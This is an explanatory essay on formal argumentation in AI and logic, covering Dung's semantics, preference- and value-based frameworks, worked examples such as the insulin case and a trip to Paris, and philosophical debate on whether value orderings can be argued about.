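# Arguing about value orderings: preferences between arguments and metalevel argumentation

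## Arguments, attacks and which arguments survive

Formal argumentation is a field of artificial intelligence and logic that studies how a reasoner should decide what to accept when arguments conflict. Its arguments are defeasible, which means that a good argument, unlike a mathematical proof, can lose its force when someone brings a better one. Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, in *An introduction to argumentation semantics*, trace the field to work by Pollock, Vreeswijk, and Simari and Loui in the early 1990s. Most research since then represents a dispute as a graph, with a point for each argument and an arrow from each argument to the ones it attacks. A rule then picks out sets of arguments that a reasoner can accept together. Often the rule yields more than one set, and a ranking of the arguments, or of the values they serve, can decide between the sets.

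Disputes about what to do often need such a ranking. In *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009) use their own trip from Liverpool to a conference in Paris as an example. Trevor argues for the plane because it is quickest, and Katie argues for the train because it is much pleasanter. Neither can deny what the other has said, and they may agree on every fact, on logic and on which argument counts against which. They disagree because Trevor ranks speed above comfort and Katie does the opposite. Similarly, two parties can accept that a higher income tax rate reduces inequality and that a lower one encourages enterprise, yet still want different rates. In this literature, values are goods that people find desirable in themselves, such as liberty or equality, and a value ordering ranks them by importance.

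A value ordering would settle the dispute about the trip, but Katie may think Trevor has the wrong ordering, and she may have reasons for thinking so. To work out whether people can argue about a value ordering under the same rules as the rest of a dispute, we first need to know what those rules are.

### Dung's framework

Most of the field builds on one paper, *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). It defines an *argumentation framework* as a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is the set of ordered pairs of arguments (x, y) in which x attacks y. The framework includes no information about what an argument claims, what its premises are or how good it is.

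Dung's opening example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One blames the other's government for blocking negotiations, because it refuses to recognise the speaker's own (call this argument p). The other makes the same complaint in return (q). The first speaker then adds that the other government is a terrorist one (r), which would justify refusing to recognise it. So p and q attack each other, r attacks q, and nothing attacks r. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker has had the last word and wins. Three definitions make that idea exact:

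- A set S of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member of S attacks a member of S.
- An argument x is *acceptable* with respect to S if, for every argument y that attacks x, some member of S attacks y. In that case S *defends* x.
- S is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

In the quarrel, {p, r} is admissible. {p} alone is also admissible, because p attacks q back and Dung's definition lets an argument defend itself this way. {q} is not admissible, because r attacks q and q does not attack r.

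Admissibility is a weak requirement that even the empty set always meets, since it has no members to defend. Dung therefore adds further conditions, and the sets that meet them are *extensions*. F(S) denotes the set of all arguments that S defends.

- A *complete* extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends, so that S = F(S).
- The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete extension. Every framework has exactly one.
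- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. Every framework has at least one.
- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, until nothing changes gives the grounded extension of a finite framework. In the quarrel, F(∅) = {r}, because r is the only argument without an attacker. Then F({r}) = {p, r}, because r attacks p's only attacker. Applying F again adds nothing, so {p, r} is the grounded extension, and here it is also the only preferred one. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses this procedure to define the accepted arguments in a method for making decisions with large language models.

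Every stable extension is preferred, but some frameworks have no stable extension. The smallest such framework has one argument, which attacks itself. Another has three arguments in a ring, each attacking the next. Each argument's only defender is the argument it attacks, so the only admissible set is the empty set, which is not stable because it attacks nothing.

When there are several extensions, a reasoner can apply a stricter or looser standard for accepting an argument. An argument is *sceptically justified* if it belongs to every extension of the chosen kind, and *credulously justified* if it belongs to at least one.

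### Four arguments worked by hand

A small graph shows how far these definitions can come apart. It has four arguments: a and b attack each other, both attack c, and c attacks d. The trip to Paris can supply the content, with two arguments added to the original pair:

- a: we should take the plane, because it is quickest.
- b: we should take the train, because it is pleasanter.
- c: we will miss the conference, because we have no way of getting there.
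- d: we should book a hotel in Paris, because we will be at the conference.

Four arguments have sixteen subsets, and only seven of those are conflict-free. The table runs each of the seven through the definitions.

| Set | Admissible | Complete | Preferred | Stable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| {a} | yes | no | no | no | no |
| {b} | yes | no | no | no | no |
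| {c} | no | no | no | no | no |
| {d} | no | no | no | no | no |
| {a, d} | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| {b, d} | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

Neither {c} nor {d} is admissible, because c does not attack its attackers, a and b, and d cannot defend itself against c. {a} is admissible, since a attacks b back, but it is not complete. Because a also attacks c, d's only attacker, {a} defends d but does not contain it. Adding d gives {a, d}, which is stable because a attacks both remaining arguments, b and c. The same steps with b in place of a lead to {b, d}. The grounded extension is empty because every argument in the graph has an attacker, so F(∅) is empty and the iteration stops there.

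*Labellings* are another way to get the same results. A labelling marks each argument as in, out or undecided. In a complete labelling, an argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, out exactly when at least one attacker is in, and undecided otherwise. If a is in, then b and c are out, and d is in because its only attacker is out. If a is out, then its only attacker, b, must be in, so c is out and d is again in. If a is undecided, then b must be undecided too, since any other label for b would force a to be in or out. That leaves c undecided, and therefore d as well. The graph thus has three complete labellings, one for each complete extension.

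A labelling distinguishes rejected arguments from undecided ones. For example, c belongs to neither {a, d} nor the empty set. Under {a, d}, c is labelled out because an accepted argument attacks it, while under the empty set it is labelled undecided.

Under preferred semantics, a and b are credulously justified, d is sceptically justified and c belongs to no preferred extension. Under grounded semantics, no argument is justified, not even d. Whether Trevor and Katie should book the hotel therefore depends on the choice of semantics, even though they would go to Paris however they settled their quarrel.

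There is a serious doubt about accepting d, although doing so looks like common sense. In *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, Horty (2002) imagines a narrator whose dying parents have half a million dollars each. A reliable brother writes that Father is leaving his money to the brother but Mother is leaving hers to the narrator. An equally reliable sister writes that Mother is leaving her money to the sister but Father is leaving his to the narrator. The letters contradict each other, but the narrator inherits half a million on either account. Horty thinks it is not safe to assume that this justifies putting down a large deposit on a yacht, and the natural worry is that both letters could be wrong. The same worry applies to d, even though d is one argument that each extension defends with a different member, while Horty's case involves a conclusion that each extension supports by a different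 argument.

Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023), in *On Floating Conclusions*, propose accepting floating conclusions by default, unless the conflict discredits the sources altogether or the conflicting claims allow a compromise from which the conclusion does not follow. They classify examples as acceptable or unacceptable based on informally asking people, most of them academics. By their test, d is acceptable, because a quarrel about comfort gives no reason to distrust Trevor or Katie, and a compromise on transport, such as the coach, would still get them to the conference.

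*Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex AFs* (2019) tested how people judge such graphs. Participants saw twelve sets of arguments in ordinary language, each with a drawing of its graph. Grounded semantics and a newer rule called CF2 predicted their answers best. These two rules disagree about d. Baroni and colleagues show that this same four-argument graph has the CF2 extensions {a, d} and {b, d}, which both contain d, while the grounded extension does not.

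### Why a mutual attack leaves two answers

The graph alone cannot settle the choice between a and b. Swapping their names leaves it unchanged, because the two still attack each other, both still attack c, and c still attacks d. Baroni and colleagues use the name *language independence* for the principle that evaluation should depend only on which arguments attack which, and they know of no semantics in the literature that violates it. Any rule that obeys the principle and returns {a, d} must also return {b, d}. If such a rule always returns a single extension, it must treat a and b alike. It cannot accept both, because they conflict, so it accepts neither.

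The standard illustration is the Nixon diamond. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to think he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a reason to think he was not. Horty considers what a reasoner might do with the two resulting extensions. People often pick one arbitrarily, which is not foolish, but two reasoners may then pick differently, and this gives no general account of what follows from the information. A reasoner could instead accept whatever at least one extension supports, but would then accept both that Nixon was a pacifist and that he was not. A third option is to accept only what every extension supports, which here means suspending judgement.

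Suspending judgement is reasonable when the question is whether Nixon was a pacifist, but it is less useful to two people who have to buy tickets. Some researchers have therefore proposed that arguments about action need only credulous justification, so that a and b both count as open options. Bench-Capon and Atkinson accept that this shows there is a choice, but object that it gives no reason for choosing one way and no means of predicting a person's next choice from earlier ones. Choosing between a and b therefore requires information that is not in the attack graph.

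### Attack and defeat, object level and metalevel

One way to bring it in is to let some attacks fail. An *attack* is the conflict itself, directed from one argument to another, before anyone has consulted a preference. A *defeat* is an attack that succeeds once preferences have been taken into account: in the usual definition x defeats y if x attacks y and y does not rank strictly above x. The preferences can have many origins, and Modgil, in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, mentions the reliability of sources, the certainty of premises, legal rules that give newer legislation priority, and value orderings. Suppose that Trevor's ordering puts a above b and leaves the other attacks alone. Then b still attacks a but no longer defeats it, and a defeats b. Run the iteration on the defeats instead of the attacks: the first step gives {a}, the second {a, d}, and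 this is now the only extension under all four of Dung's definitions. Katie's ordering gives {b, d} in the same way. (Some early papers use the words "attack" and "defeat" the other way round.)

The ranking used above is not itself an argument in the graph. Trevor's case for the plane belongs to the *object level*, which contains arguments about the matter in dispute, here how to travel. The claim that his case is stronger than Katie's belongs to the *metalevel*, which contains arguments about those arguments. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Metalevel Argumentation*, count "x is justified" and "x attacks y" among metalevel claims. A *preference argument* is a metalevel argument whose conclusion is that one argument, or one value, ranks above another. Trevor might offer argument e, that speed ranks above comfort this time because the first session starts early. Katie might answer with argument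 f, that comfort ranks above speed because they both need to work on the way. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, observe that information about preferences is often just as conflicting and open to challenge as the information it is supposed to sort out. Here, e and f contradict each other, so each attacks the other, and if there are no other arguments, {e} and {f} are both preferred extensions.

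## Frameworks that take a ranking of arguments or values as given

Trevor's e and Katie's f are arguments about what should rank above what. The earliest formal systems that use rankings do not represent such arguments. They take a ranking as input, along with the attack graph, and determine which arguments are acceptable.

### Ranking the arguments

Amgoud and Cayrol introduced *preference-based argumentation frameworks* in 1998. Each framework adds a relation ≥ to Dung's pair, giving a triple (A, R, ≥). A and R are the arguments and attacks as before, and x ≥ y means that x is at least as strong as y. The relation must be a preorder, meaning that every argument is at least as strong as itself, and if x ≥ y and y ≥ z then x ≥ z. An argument x ranks strictly above y, written x > y, when x ≥ y holds and y ≥ x does not. An attack by x on y fails if y > x, and the remaining attacks determine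 the extensions, as they did under Trevor's ordering.

In *ABA+*, Čyras and Toni (2016) give an example in which Zed hears two friends at a party predict the result of a Dutch referendum on EU membership. Ann expects the Dutch to leave and Bob expects them to stay, so their arguments attack each other. Zed trusts Bob more, knowing that Ann likes big claims based on dubious assumptions, so only Bob's argument survives.

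A preorder may leave two arguments uncompared, in which case an attack between them succeeds. If the ranking is based on how certain the premises are, a common rule makes each argument as strong as its least certain premise.

### Ranking the values

A preference-based framework holds a single ranking, so Trevor and Katie would need one each, and neither ranking would show that they disagree about speed and comfort. Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* addresses both problems with an idea from Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher of law. Perelman held that people argue to persuade a particular audience, and that an argument's force depends partly on who that audience is. He wrote that people oppose each other over a decision because they disagree about which rule applies, which ends matter, what a value means and how to describe the facts, not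 "because they commit some error of logic or calculation". Both sides in a court case may have sound arguments, and the judge must still prefer one of them.

Bench-Capon and Atkinson give a political example. When Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to cut income tax for high earners in the 1980s, one argument was that people deserve to keep more of what they earn. This argument was popular at party conferences, where many in the audience had high incomes. Most voters did not pay the higher rates, so the government gave the country a different argument, that the benefits would trickle down to everyone.

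A *value-based argumentation framework* has five parts, (A, R, V, val, P). V is a set of values, val assigns to each argument the one value it promotes, and P is a set of audiences, each of which is an ordering of V. For a given audience, x defeats y if x attacks y and the audience does not rank val(y) above val(x), so an attack between arguments that promote the same value always succeeds.

Definitions of an audience vary. Bench-Capon's lets an audience leave some values unranked. *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011) also counts any partial ordering of values as an audience, and calls an audience *specific* if it ranks every pair of values. Most results about these frameworks concern specific audiences.

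For a single audience, values add convenience but no expressive power. Kaci and van der Torre (2008), in *Preference-based argumentation*, prove that every value-based framework with a fixed audience corresponds to a preference-based framework, and vice versa. Perelman's idea adds the comparison between audiences. One can evaluate the same graph under each audience's ordering and see which arguments are accepted under all of them.

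Some arguments in a practical dispute rest on facts, not on values that people may rank as they please. If there is a rail strike, Katie cannot take the train however much she likes comfort. Bench-Capon and Atkinson assign factual arguments a special value, truth, and require every audience to rank it first, so that no audience can reject a fact because it prefers comfort.

### The insulin case

Bench-Capon's main example is a case that Coleman and Christie had discussed before him. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. Before he collapses he rushes to the house of Carla, another diabetic, finds that she is out, goes in and uses some of her insulin. A condensed version needs three arguments:

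- l (life): Hal may take the insulin whether or not he can pay for it, because he will die without it.
- p1 (property): taking the insulin infringes Carla's right to her property.
- p2 (property): Hal must replace the insulin, and if he does, he has not infringed Carla's right.

Here p1 attacks l, because the infringement is a reason against taking the insulin. p2 attacks p1, because compensation removes the infringement. l attacks p2, because a person who may take the insulin without being able to pay does not owe a replacement as a condition of taking it. The result is a ring of three arguments, a graph that Modgil and Bench-Capon also use, to show how a dispute can bring out a value ordering. Dung's definitions alone accept nothing in such a ring. With two values there are two audiences:

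| | Life above property | Property above life |
|---|---|---|
| p1 attacks l | fails | succeeds |
| p2 attacks p1 | succeeds | succeeds |
| l attacks p2 | succeeds | fails |
| Extension | {l, p1} | {l, p2} |

If life ranks higher, nothing defeats l. Because l defeats p2, the only attacker of p1, p1 survives too. This audience concludes that Hal may take the insulin, that doing so infringes Carla's right, and that he need not replace it. If property ranks higher, nothing defeats p2. Because p2 defeats p1, l has no surviving attacker, so this audience concludes that Hal may take the insulin and must replace it.

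An argument is *objectively acceptable* if it belongs to every preferred extension of every audience, and *subjectively acceptable* if it belongs to a preferred extension of at least one. An argument that no audience accepts is *indefensible*. In the insulin case, l is objectively acceptable, while p1 and p2 are only subjectively acceptable. Hal's defender therefore does not need to persuade anyone that life comes first. Bench-Capon proves more generally in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* that in any ring of three arguments with two values, the argument whose value differs from the other two is objectively acceptable.

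An argument can be objectively acceptable without being sceptically justified in the plain graph, and vice versa. Bench-Capon's fuller version of the case splits l into two arguments that both promote life. Argument l1 is that Hal may take the insulin to save his life, and l2 is that nobody should die for being poor, so Hal owes no replacement. Now l2 attacks p2, p2 attacks p1, and p1 attacks l1. Without values, the only preferred extension is {l2, p1}. With values, the life-first audience accepts {l1, l2, p1} and the property-first audience accepts {l1, l2, p2}. Both audiences accept l1, so it is objectively acceptable although it is not sceptically justified in the plain graph, while p1 is sceptically justified there but not objectively acceptable, because the property-first audience rejects it.

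People may not reason as these frameworks prescribe. *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* reports four experiments, the first of which gave 64 Argentine undergraduates a version of the insulin case with four arguments. The students said which values each argument promoted, how they ranked life and property, which arguments were incompatible or defeated one another, and which won. Across the experiments, people's acceptance of an argument was associated with how important they considered its values, regardless of the attacks and defeats they perceived. They tended to accept only arguments for values they held, and objective acceptance was infrequent. The experimenters do not think this refutes the frameworks as a standard of good reasoning, since people's actual reasoning is not such a standard. But the results do count against using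 objective acceptability to predict what will persuade a mixed audience.

### Why each audience gets one answer

In the insulin case, each audience had exactly one preferred extension. Bench-Capon proves that this holds whenever the framework is finite and has no *single-value cycle*, which is a ring of attacks among arguments that all promote the same value. The proof assumes that the audience ranks every pair of values, and it can go as follows.

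1. Suppose that the audience's defeats formed a cycle. Whenever x defeats y, the value of y does not rank above the value of x, so values never rise as one follows the arrows. A cycle returns to where it started, so they cannot fall either. All the arguments in the cycle must then promote one value, and we assumed that there is no such cycle. The defeats therefore form no cycle at all.
2. Some argument has no defeater. Otherwise one could walk backwards from defeater to defeater for ever, and in a finite graph the walk would sooner or later return to an argument it had already visited, which would make a cycle.
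3. Accept every argument that has no defeater, and discard every argument that these defeat. The remaining graph still has no cycle, so unless it is empty it again contains an argument without a defeater. Repeat until no arguments remain. Each round accepts at least one argument, so the process ends with every argument either accepted or discarded.
4. The accepted arguments form the grounded extension, and every preferred extension contains the grounded extension. Because the accepted arguments defeat all the others, no conflict-free set can contain them and anything more. They are therefore the only preferred extension, and it is not empty.

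For a single audience, grounded and preferred semantics therefore now give the same set, so the audience no longer has to choose between them. Trevor and Katie's hotel booking depended on that choice.

Both conditions matter. If an audience does not rank life against property, all three attacks in the insulin ring succeed and the only preferred extension is empty. Kaci and van der Torre observe that arguments such as l are objectively acceptable only because the definition excludes audiences with no preference between the two values.

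Bench-Capon defends the ban on single-value cycles by calling an odd cycle a kind of paradox and an even one a dilemma that people should resolve before they build practical arguments on it. He takes any single-value cycle as a sure sign of flawed reasoning, which seems too strong. Suppose a rescue team can reach only one of two stranded climbers. The arguments for going to each climber attack each other, and both promote life. The team can't use an ordering of values to decide between them, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

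Preference-based frameworks have a similar gap when the ranking is partial. Take a ring in which w attacks x, x attacks y, y attacks z and z attacks w, where w ranks above x and y above z, with no other comparisons. No attack fails, so {w, y} and {x, z} both remain as preferred extensions, although each member of {x, z} ranks below a member of {w, y}. Amgoud and Vesic (2014), in *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks*, therefore also use preferences after computing the extensions, to compare them as whole sets and keep the best.

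### The cost of checking every audience

The computation is easy for one known audience, since the procedure in step 3 takes time proportional to the number of attacks. Questions about all possible audiences are harder because n values have n! complete orderings (120 for five values and more than 3.6 million for ten).

Dunne and Bench-Capon showed in 2004 that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable is NP-complete, and that deciding whether it is objectively acceptable is coNP-complete. For subjective acceptability, a proposed ordering can be checked quickly, but finding a suitable one may require a long search. For objective acceptability, a single ordering under which the argument fails is a quick disproof, but a proof must cover every ordering. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method is fast on all instances of either problem.

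This is less serious in practice. Many disputes set one value against another, and two values have only two orderings, so two runs are enough. If the participants have revealed their orderings, one run for each participant settles what they can agree on. Bench-Capon also shows that someone tracing a line of attacks back from an argument can stop as soon as a value comes up again. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add in *Value-based Argumentation* that Dunne later found a large class of frameworks for which both questions can be solved quickly. The worst case would matter more to someone who wanted to certify that a policy was acceptable under every ordering of twenty values.

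### Removing an attack or reversing it

Both extensions in the insulin case contain an argument and its attacker. In {l, p1}, p1 attacks l, and in {l, p2}, l attacks p2. This is possible because a failed attack disappears. If two arguments attack each other and one ranks higher, its attack remains, so the two can't be in the same extension. If only one attacks the other and that attack fails, no attack remains between them to prevent this.

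Amgoud and Vesic consider this a serious fault because an extension is supposed to be a coherent position. In their example, an expert says that a violin is expensive because Stradivari made it, and a three-year-old says that Stradivari did not make it. The child's argument attacks a premise of the expert's argument, but the expert's argument does not attack the child's. The attack fails because the expert is far more reliable. Both arguments are then acceptable, so a reasoner ends up believing both that Stradivari made the violin and that he did not.

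The same thing happens in formal logic. In *A new approach for preference-based argumentation frameworks*, Amgoud and Vesic start from three formulas that cannot all be true: x, "if x then y", and not-y. Suppose x is more certain than the other two. One argument consists of x alone. A second derives not-x from "if x then y" and not-y, and so attacks the first. The first does not attack the second, because x does not contradict either of its premises on its own. If an argument is as strong as its least certain premise, the argument for x is stronger, so the attack on it fails. One of the resulting extensions then supports both x and not-x.

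Kaci has argued that conflict is symmetric by nature and that a one-way attack already has a preference built into it, which suggests making every attack mutual as a possible fix. Amgoud and Vesic reply that in standard logics symmetric attacks themselves lead to inconsistent conclusions when a contradiction requires three or more formulas together, as it does here.

Their 2014 remedy reverses the failed attack. If x attacks y and y > x, then y defeats x instead. The expert's argument defeats the child's, and the argument for x defeats the argument for not-x. ABA+ applies the same idea to arguments that rest on explicit assumptions. An attack normally runs from the assumptions that support it to the assumption it contradicts, but it runs the other way if any supporting assumption ranks strictly below the one under attack. Reversal changes nothing for Ann and Bob, because their arguments already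 attacked each other.

Instead of deleting or reversing attacks, Amgoud and Vesic's earlier paper leaves them as they are and changes the semantics to compare whole sets of arguments using both attacks and preferences. Bernreiter (2022), in *Abstract Argumentation with Conditional Preferences*, counts four established ways to reduce a framework with preferences to a plain graph.

In disputes about action, however, it can be desirable to accept both an argument and its attacker. Modgil and Bench-Capon consider someone who wants to go to a restaurant to enjoy the food. A friend objects that the restaurant is very expensive. If the diner ranks good food above saving money, the objection is not enough reason to stay away, but the restaurant is still expensive. The diner can accept both arguments and go. Modgil and Bench-Capon agree that accepting both would be wrong if the arguments described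 incompatible states of affairs, as competing beliefs about the world often do.

Using reversal changes the outcome of the insulin case considerably. For the life-first audience, l attacks both p1 and p2, so the extension is {l}. For the property-first audience, p2 attacks both p1 and l, so the extension is {p2}. No argument is objectively acceptable any more, and the audiences no longer agree that Hal may take the insulin. The life-first audience also no longer accepts p1, which expressed the view that Carla was wronged even though Hal was right to act.

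Deletion gives the better account of {l, p1}, because an act can be justified and still infringe someone's right. The case of {l, p2} is less clear. "Hal may take the insulin" is compatible with "Hal must replace it", but the clause "whether or not he can pay" fits poorly with a duty to replace. An argument and its attacker can stand together if the attack represents a drawback, but not if it represents a contradiction. Dung's attack relation does not distinguish the two, so users of such a framework have to decide which one an attack represents before choosing between deletion and reversal.

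### Arguments that serve several values

A value-based framework gives each argument exactly one value, which is often unrealistic. Kaci and van der Torre use the example of someone who wants to watch a football final so they can discuss it with friends the next day. The argument for watching promotes both enjoyment and social life. People in the insulin experiments also often saw one argument as promoting several values.

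With one value per argument, "life ranks above property" means that every argument for life ranks above every argument for property. That reading breaks down as soon as one argument promotes both, because the argument would have to rank above itself. Kaci and van der Torre therefore distinguish three readings of "v ranks above w":

- every argument for v ranks above every argument for w;
- at least one argument for v ranks above every argument for w;
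- every argument for v ranks above at least one argument for w.

The two weaker readings can still hold when the values overlap somewhat, but they leave much of the ranking undetermined. Kaci and van der Torre complete it with default rules. The optimistic rule, which they pair with the second reading, ranks each argument as high as the stated preferences allow, and the pessimistic rule, which they pair with the third, ranks each as low as those preferences allow.

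The default rank given to a value the audience has not ranked can decide whether an argument is accepted. Suppose x, y and z each promote a different value, y and z attack each other, and the audience has said only that x's value ranks above y's. The optimistic rule ranks z's value equal to x's, so z defeats y and the grounded extension is {x, z}. The pessimistic rule ranks z's value equal to y's, so y and z defeat each other and the grounded extension is {x}.

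The insulin experiments led to two other definitions of when an attack fails. In the first, an attack fails if the target promotes a value that ranks above all the attacker's values. In the second, each value has a numerical importance, and each argument promotes it to some degree. An argument's strength is the sum of importance times degree over all values, and an attack fails if the target is stronger than the attacker.

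The ordering rule and the sum can disagree about the trip to Paris. Let speed have importance 5, and comfort and company 3 each. Suppose the plane promotes only speed and the train promotes both comfort and company, all to degree 1. The plane wins under the ordering rule because speed ranks above everything the train offers, but the train wins under the sum, 6 to 5. The sum allows several lesser values to outweigh a greater one, which seems to match how many people choose, but it requires numbers that few people could give for life and property.

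### A ranking without reasons

Bench-Capon observes that a judge who prefers one sound argument to another owes the parties an explanation. The preference should be "rational, or at least capable of rationalization". Value orderings provide part of that explanation by letting the judge say that l prevails over p1 because life matters more than property. But if Carla's lawyer asks why life matters more, the framework provides no reason, because an audience is only an ordering of values.

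Suppose the judge replies that property can be replaced and a life cannot. This is a preference argument, and there is no good way to add it to the graph. It supports the claim that p1's attack on l should fail, but in these frameworks an argument can attack only another argument, not an attack. Nor does it attack p1, since the judge grants that Hal infringes Carla's right.

The judge could still treat it as an attack on p1, but it would then need a value. If that value is life, the attack fails for everyone who ranks property higher, the only people the judge has to convince. If the value is truth, the attack succeeds for every audience, which gives a contestable moral claim the status of a fact.

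## Reasoning with a value ordering and reasoning about one

A person reasons *with* a value ordering when she takes it as fixed and works out what to do or accept, and *about* it when she tries to justify, revise or reject it. The judge who tells Carla's lawyer that people can replace property but not a life is reasoning about an ordering, because the judge is arguing for the conclusion that life ranks above property. In a value-based framework, the same ranking is an input.

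Reasoning with an ordering can be enough to solve a problem with several steps. Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply it to an old puzzle in which a farmer must get a dog, a chicken and a bag of seeds across a river. His boat holds only him and one of the three. If he leaves the dog alone with the chicken, the dog will eat it, and if he leaves the chicken alone with the seeds, the chicken will eat them. The farmer cares most about keeping his possessions, then about making progress, then about the dog's company. He takes the chicken first, because no other move promotes a value without demoting a more important one. Later he could take either the seeds or the dog, and he picks the dog for its company. He solves the whole puzzle this way, without planning ahead or asking whether company should rank last.

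Atkinson and Bench-Capon also list seventeen questions that a critic can put to an argument for an action. Three of them introduce another value that is at stake, and one is about whether the stated value is a legitimate value, but none is about whether the ordering is right.

### Four rankings

It is easy to confuse four things that people rank when they argue about what to do:

| A ranking of | Example from the trip to Paris |
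|---|---|
| options | Taking the train is better than taking the plane. |
| arguments | Katie's argument for the train is stronger than Trevor's for the plane. |
| values | Comfort matters more than speed. |
| value orderings | It is better to put comfort above speed than to put speed above comfort. |

All four can differ, although a value-based framework derives its ranking of arguments from a ranking of values, which can make those two look the same. Zed found Bob's prediction about the Dutch referendum more credible than Ann's, but could still have hoped that Ann was right. Katie could rank comfort above speed and still take the plane if the only trains left had no free seats. Trevor could rank speed first and think that people who put comfort first have a better attitude to life.

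The wording of a claim often doesn't show which ranking it expresses. In an example from Modgil and Bench-Capon, Tweedledum reports that he saw Alice playing croquet, and Tweedledee denies that she was. We know that Tweedledum is a reliable witness and that Tweedledee contradicts his brother on principle. Here "this source is more reliable" ranks Tweedledum's argument above Tweedledee's, so Tweedledee's attack fails. If a newspaper editor is deciding which twin to hire, the same sentence is an ordinary object-level reason for choosing one option. The sentence ranks no values in either case, although an editor who hires a slow, reliable reporter over a quick, careless one is probably putting accuracy above speed.

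The claim "Life matters more than property" ranks two values. In Hal's case it determines whether p1's attack on l succeeds, so it belongs to the metalevel. A committee drafting a constitution may dispute the claim itself, and then it belongs to the object level. Whether a claim is metalevel therefore depends on the dispute as well as on its content. A sociologist might use almost the same words to report what most people in a country believe. That report is a factual claim and does not by itself give anyone a reason to agree with them.

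"I wish I cared less about money" is the hardest of these sentences to classify. Suppose the diner from the restaurant example ranks saving money above good food, and wishes she didn't. The objection that the restaurant is expensive defeats her argument for going under her actual ordering, but not under the one she would like to have. A value-based framework can evaluate the graph under either ordering, but it can't represent which one she has and which one she wants. But she may not be criticising her ordering at all. If worry about money keeps her awake, she may want to care less about it just so that she can sleep. She would then be ranking two states of her own mind as options, using an ordering that she does not question.

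### Searle's argument

Writers on value-based argumentation often cite the philosopher John Searle for the idea that value orderings result from reasoning. He makes this argument in *Rationality in Action* (2001), in a chapter that also appeared in Spanish as *¿Por qué no hay ninguna lógica deductiva de la razón práctica?* (Searle, 2011). There he asks why nobody has produced an accepted deductive logic for reasoning about what to do.

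Someone who believes that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man is committed to believing that Socrates is mortal. Desires don't commit a person in the same way. A passenger may want the subway to be less crowded and believe that killing everyone else on it would achieve this, without being committed to wanting to kill them. Searle accepts that the inference becomes valid if we add that she wants to reach her goal in the best way, all things considered, but he thinks this trivialises the problem, because the difficult part was working out which way is best.

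His main example happens to be a flight to Paris. He wants to go, and flying is the best way to get there, so he has a reason to want to fly. But he does not want to spend the money, queue in airports, eat airline food or sit beside people who put their elbows where he is trying to put his. He can therefore reason his way both to wanting to fly and to wanting not to. An obvious answer is that he simply prefers flying in discomfort to staying at home in comfort. Searle thinks this is fine as far as it goes, but that it puts the preference in the wrong place. One can set out his argument in four steps, the third of which he leaves implicit:

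1. A rational person's desires, needs and obligations conflict, and practical reasoning consists largely of deciding between them.
2. People typically arrive at ordered preferences by doing this reasoning.
3. Anything that all practical reasoning presupposes must be in place before the reasoning starts.
4. Ordered preferences therefore "cannot be treated as its universal presupposition", in the English text that Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, quote.

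Searle supports the claim about conflict with the idea of *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to match the world, so if the two differ, the belief is wrong. A desire represents how someone would like the world to be, so it is not wrong if the world is different. Searle can rationally want to be in Berkeley and in Paris at the same time, but he cannot rationally believe that he is in both. He points out that direction of fit is not the whole explanation. A hypothesis is also about how the world is, yet a scientist can entertain two incompatible hypotheses because she is not committed to the truth of either. Intentions have the same direction of fit as desires but must be consistent, because they are meant to cause actions and nobody can both go and stay. Practical reasoning therefore has to derive consistent intentions from desires that may conflict.

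Searle also claims that perfectly rational agents with perfect information and shared standards of rationality would still disagree, because they would probably have different values and interests, each rationally acceptable. Atkinson and Bench-Capon again explain this by direction of fit. Beliefs have to match the one actual world, but people can choose among many possible futures, and preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate is not irrational. They see the same pattern in law, where precedents often leave judges free to decide for either party. They note that the US Supreme Court split five to four in almost a fifth of its cases between 2000 and 2018. These splits are weak evidence about ideal agents, because real judges can lack information and make mistakes.

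Direction of fit also shows only that no fact about the world makes a value ordering false, which is less than this use of it requires. It leaves open whether something else could make one ordering better than another. Most people would say that someone who lets a stranger drown to keep his shoes clean is wrong about what matters, even if he has every fact right. Searle needs only the weaker claim that more than one ordering can survive criticism. That claim is plausible, but he has to defend it by looking at particular values.

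Argumentation theorists also treat Searle's argument about ranking options as an argument about ranking values. When Bench-Capon and colleagues quote the passage, they add a gloss in square brackets saying that Searle is rejecting the idea that "we can rank values in advance". In the chapter itself, he is discussing a preference for flying in discomfort over staying at home in comfort, which is a ranking of options. Trevor could agree with every step of the argument and still have ranked speed above comfort long before he heard of the conference. He would then be reasoning from his value ordering to his preference for the plane, just as in a value-based framework.

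Extending the argument to values requires a further premise, and Bench-Capon and colleagues offer one, that no agent can say how its aspirations rank outside a particular context. This seems right for speed and comfort. If Trevor puts speed first for a conference and comfort first for a honeymoon, he has no single ordering of the two to apply to a new trip. The premise is less convincing for life and property, which many people would rank without asking about the circumstances.

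Even with the extra premise, the words "typically" and "universal" limit the conclusion. It is consistent with people bringing an ordering from one dispute to the next, or starting with a partial one, like an audience that leaves some values unranked.

### Does reason rank ultimate ends?

David Hume held that reason is the slave of the passions. His followers think that people can use reasoning to work out how to get what they want, but not what to want for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* lists among the main questions of its subject whether the norms of practical reason help people to reflect critically on their ends or are only instrumental.

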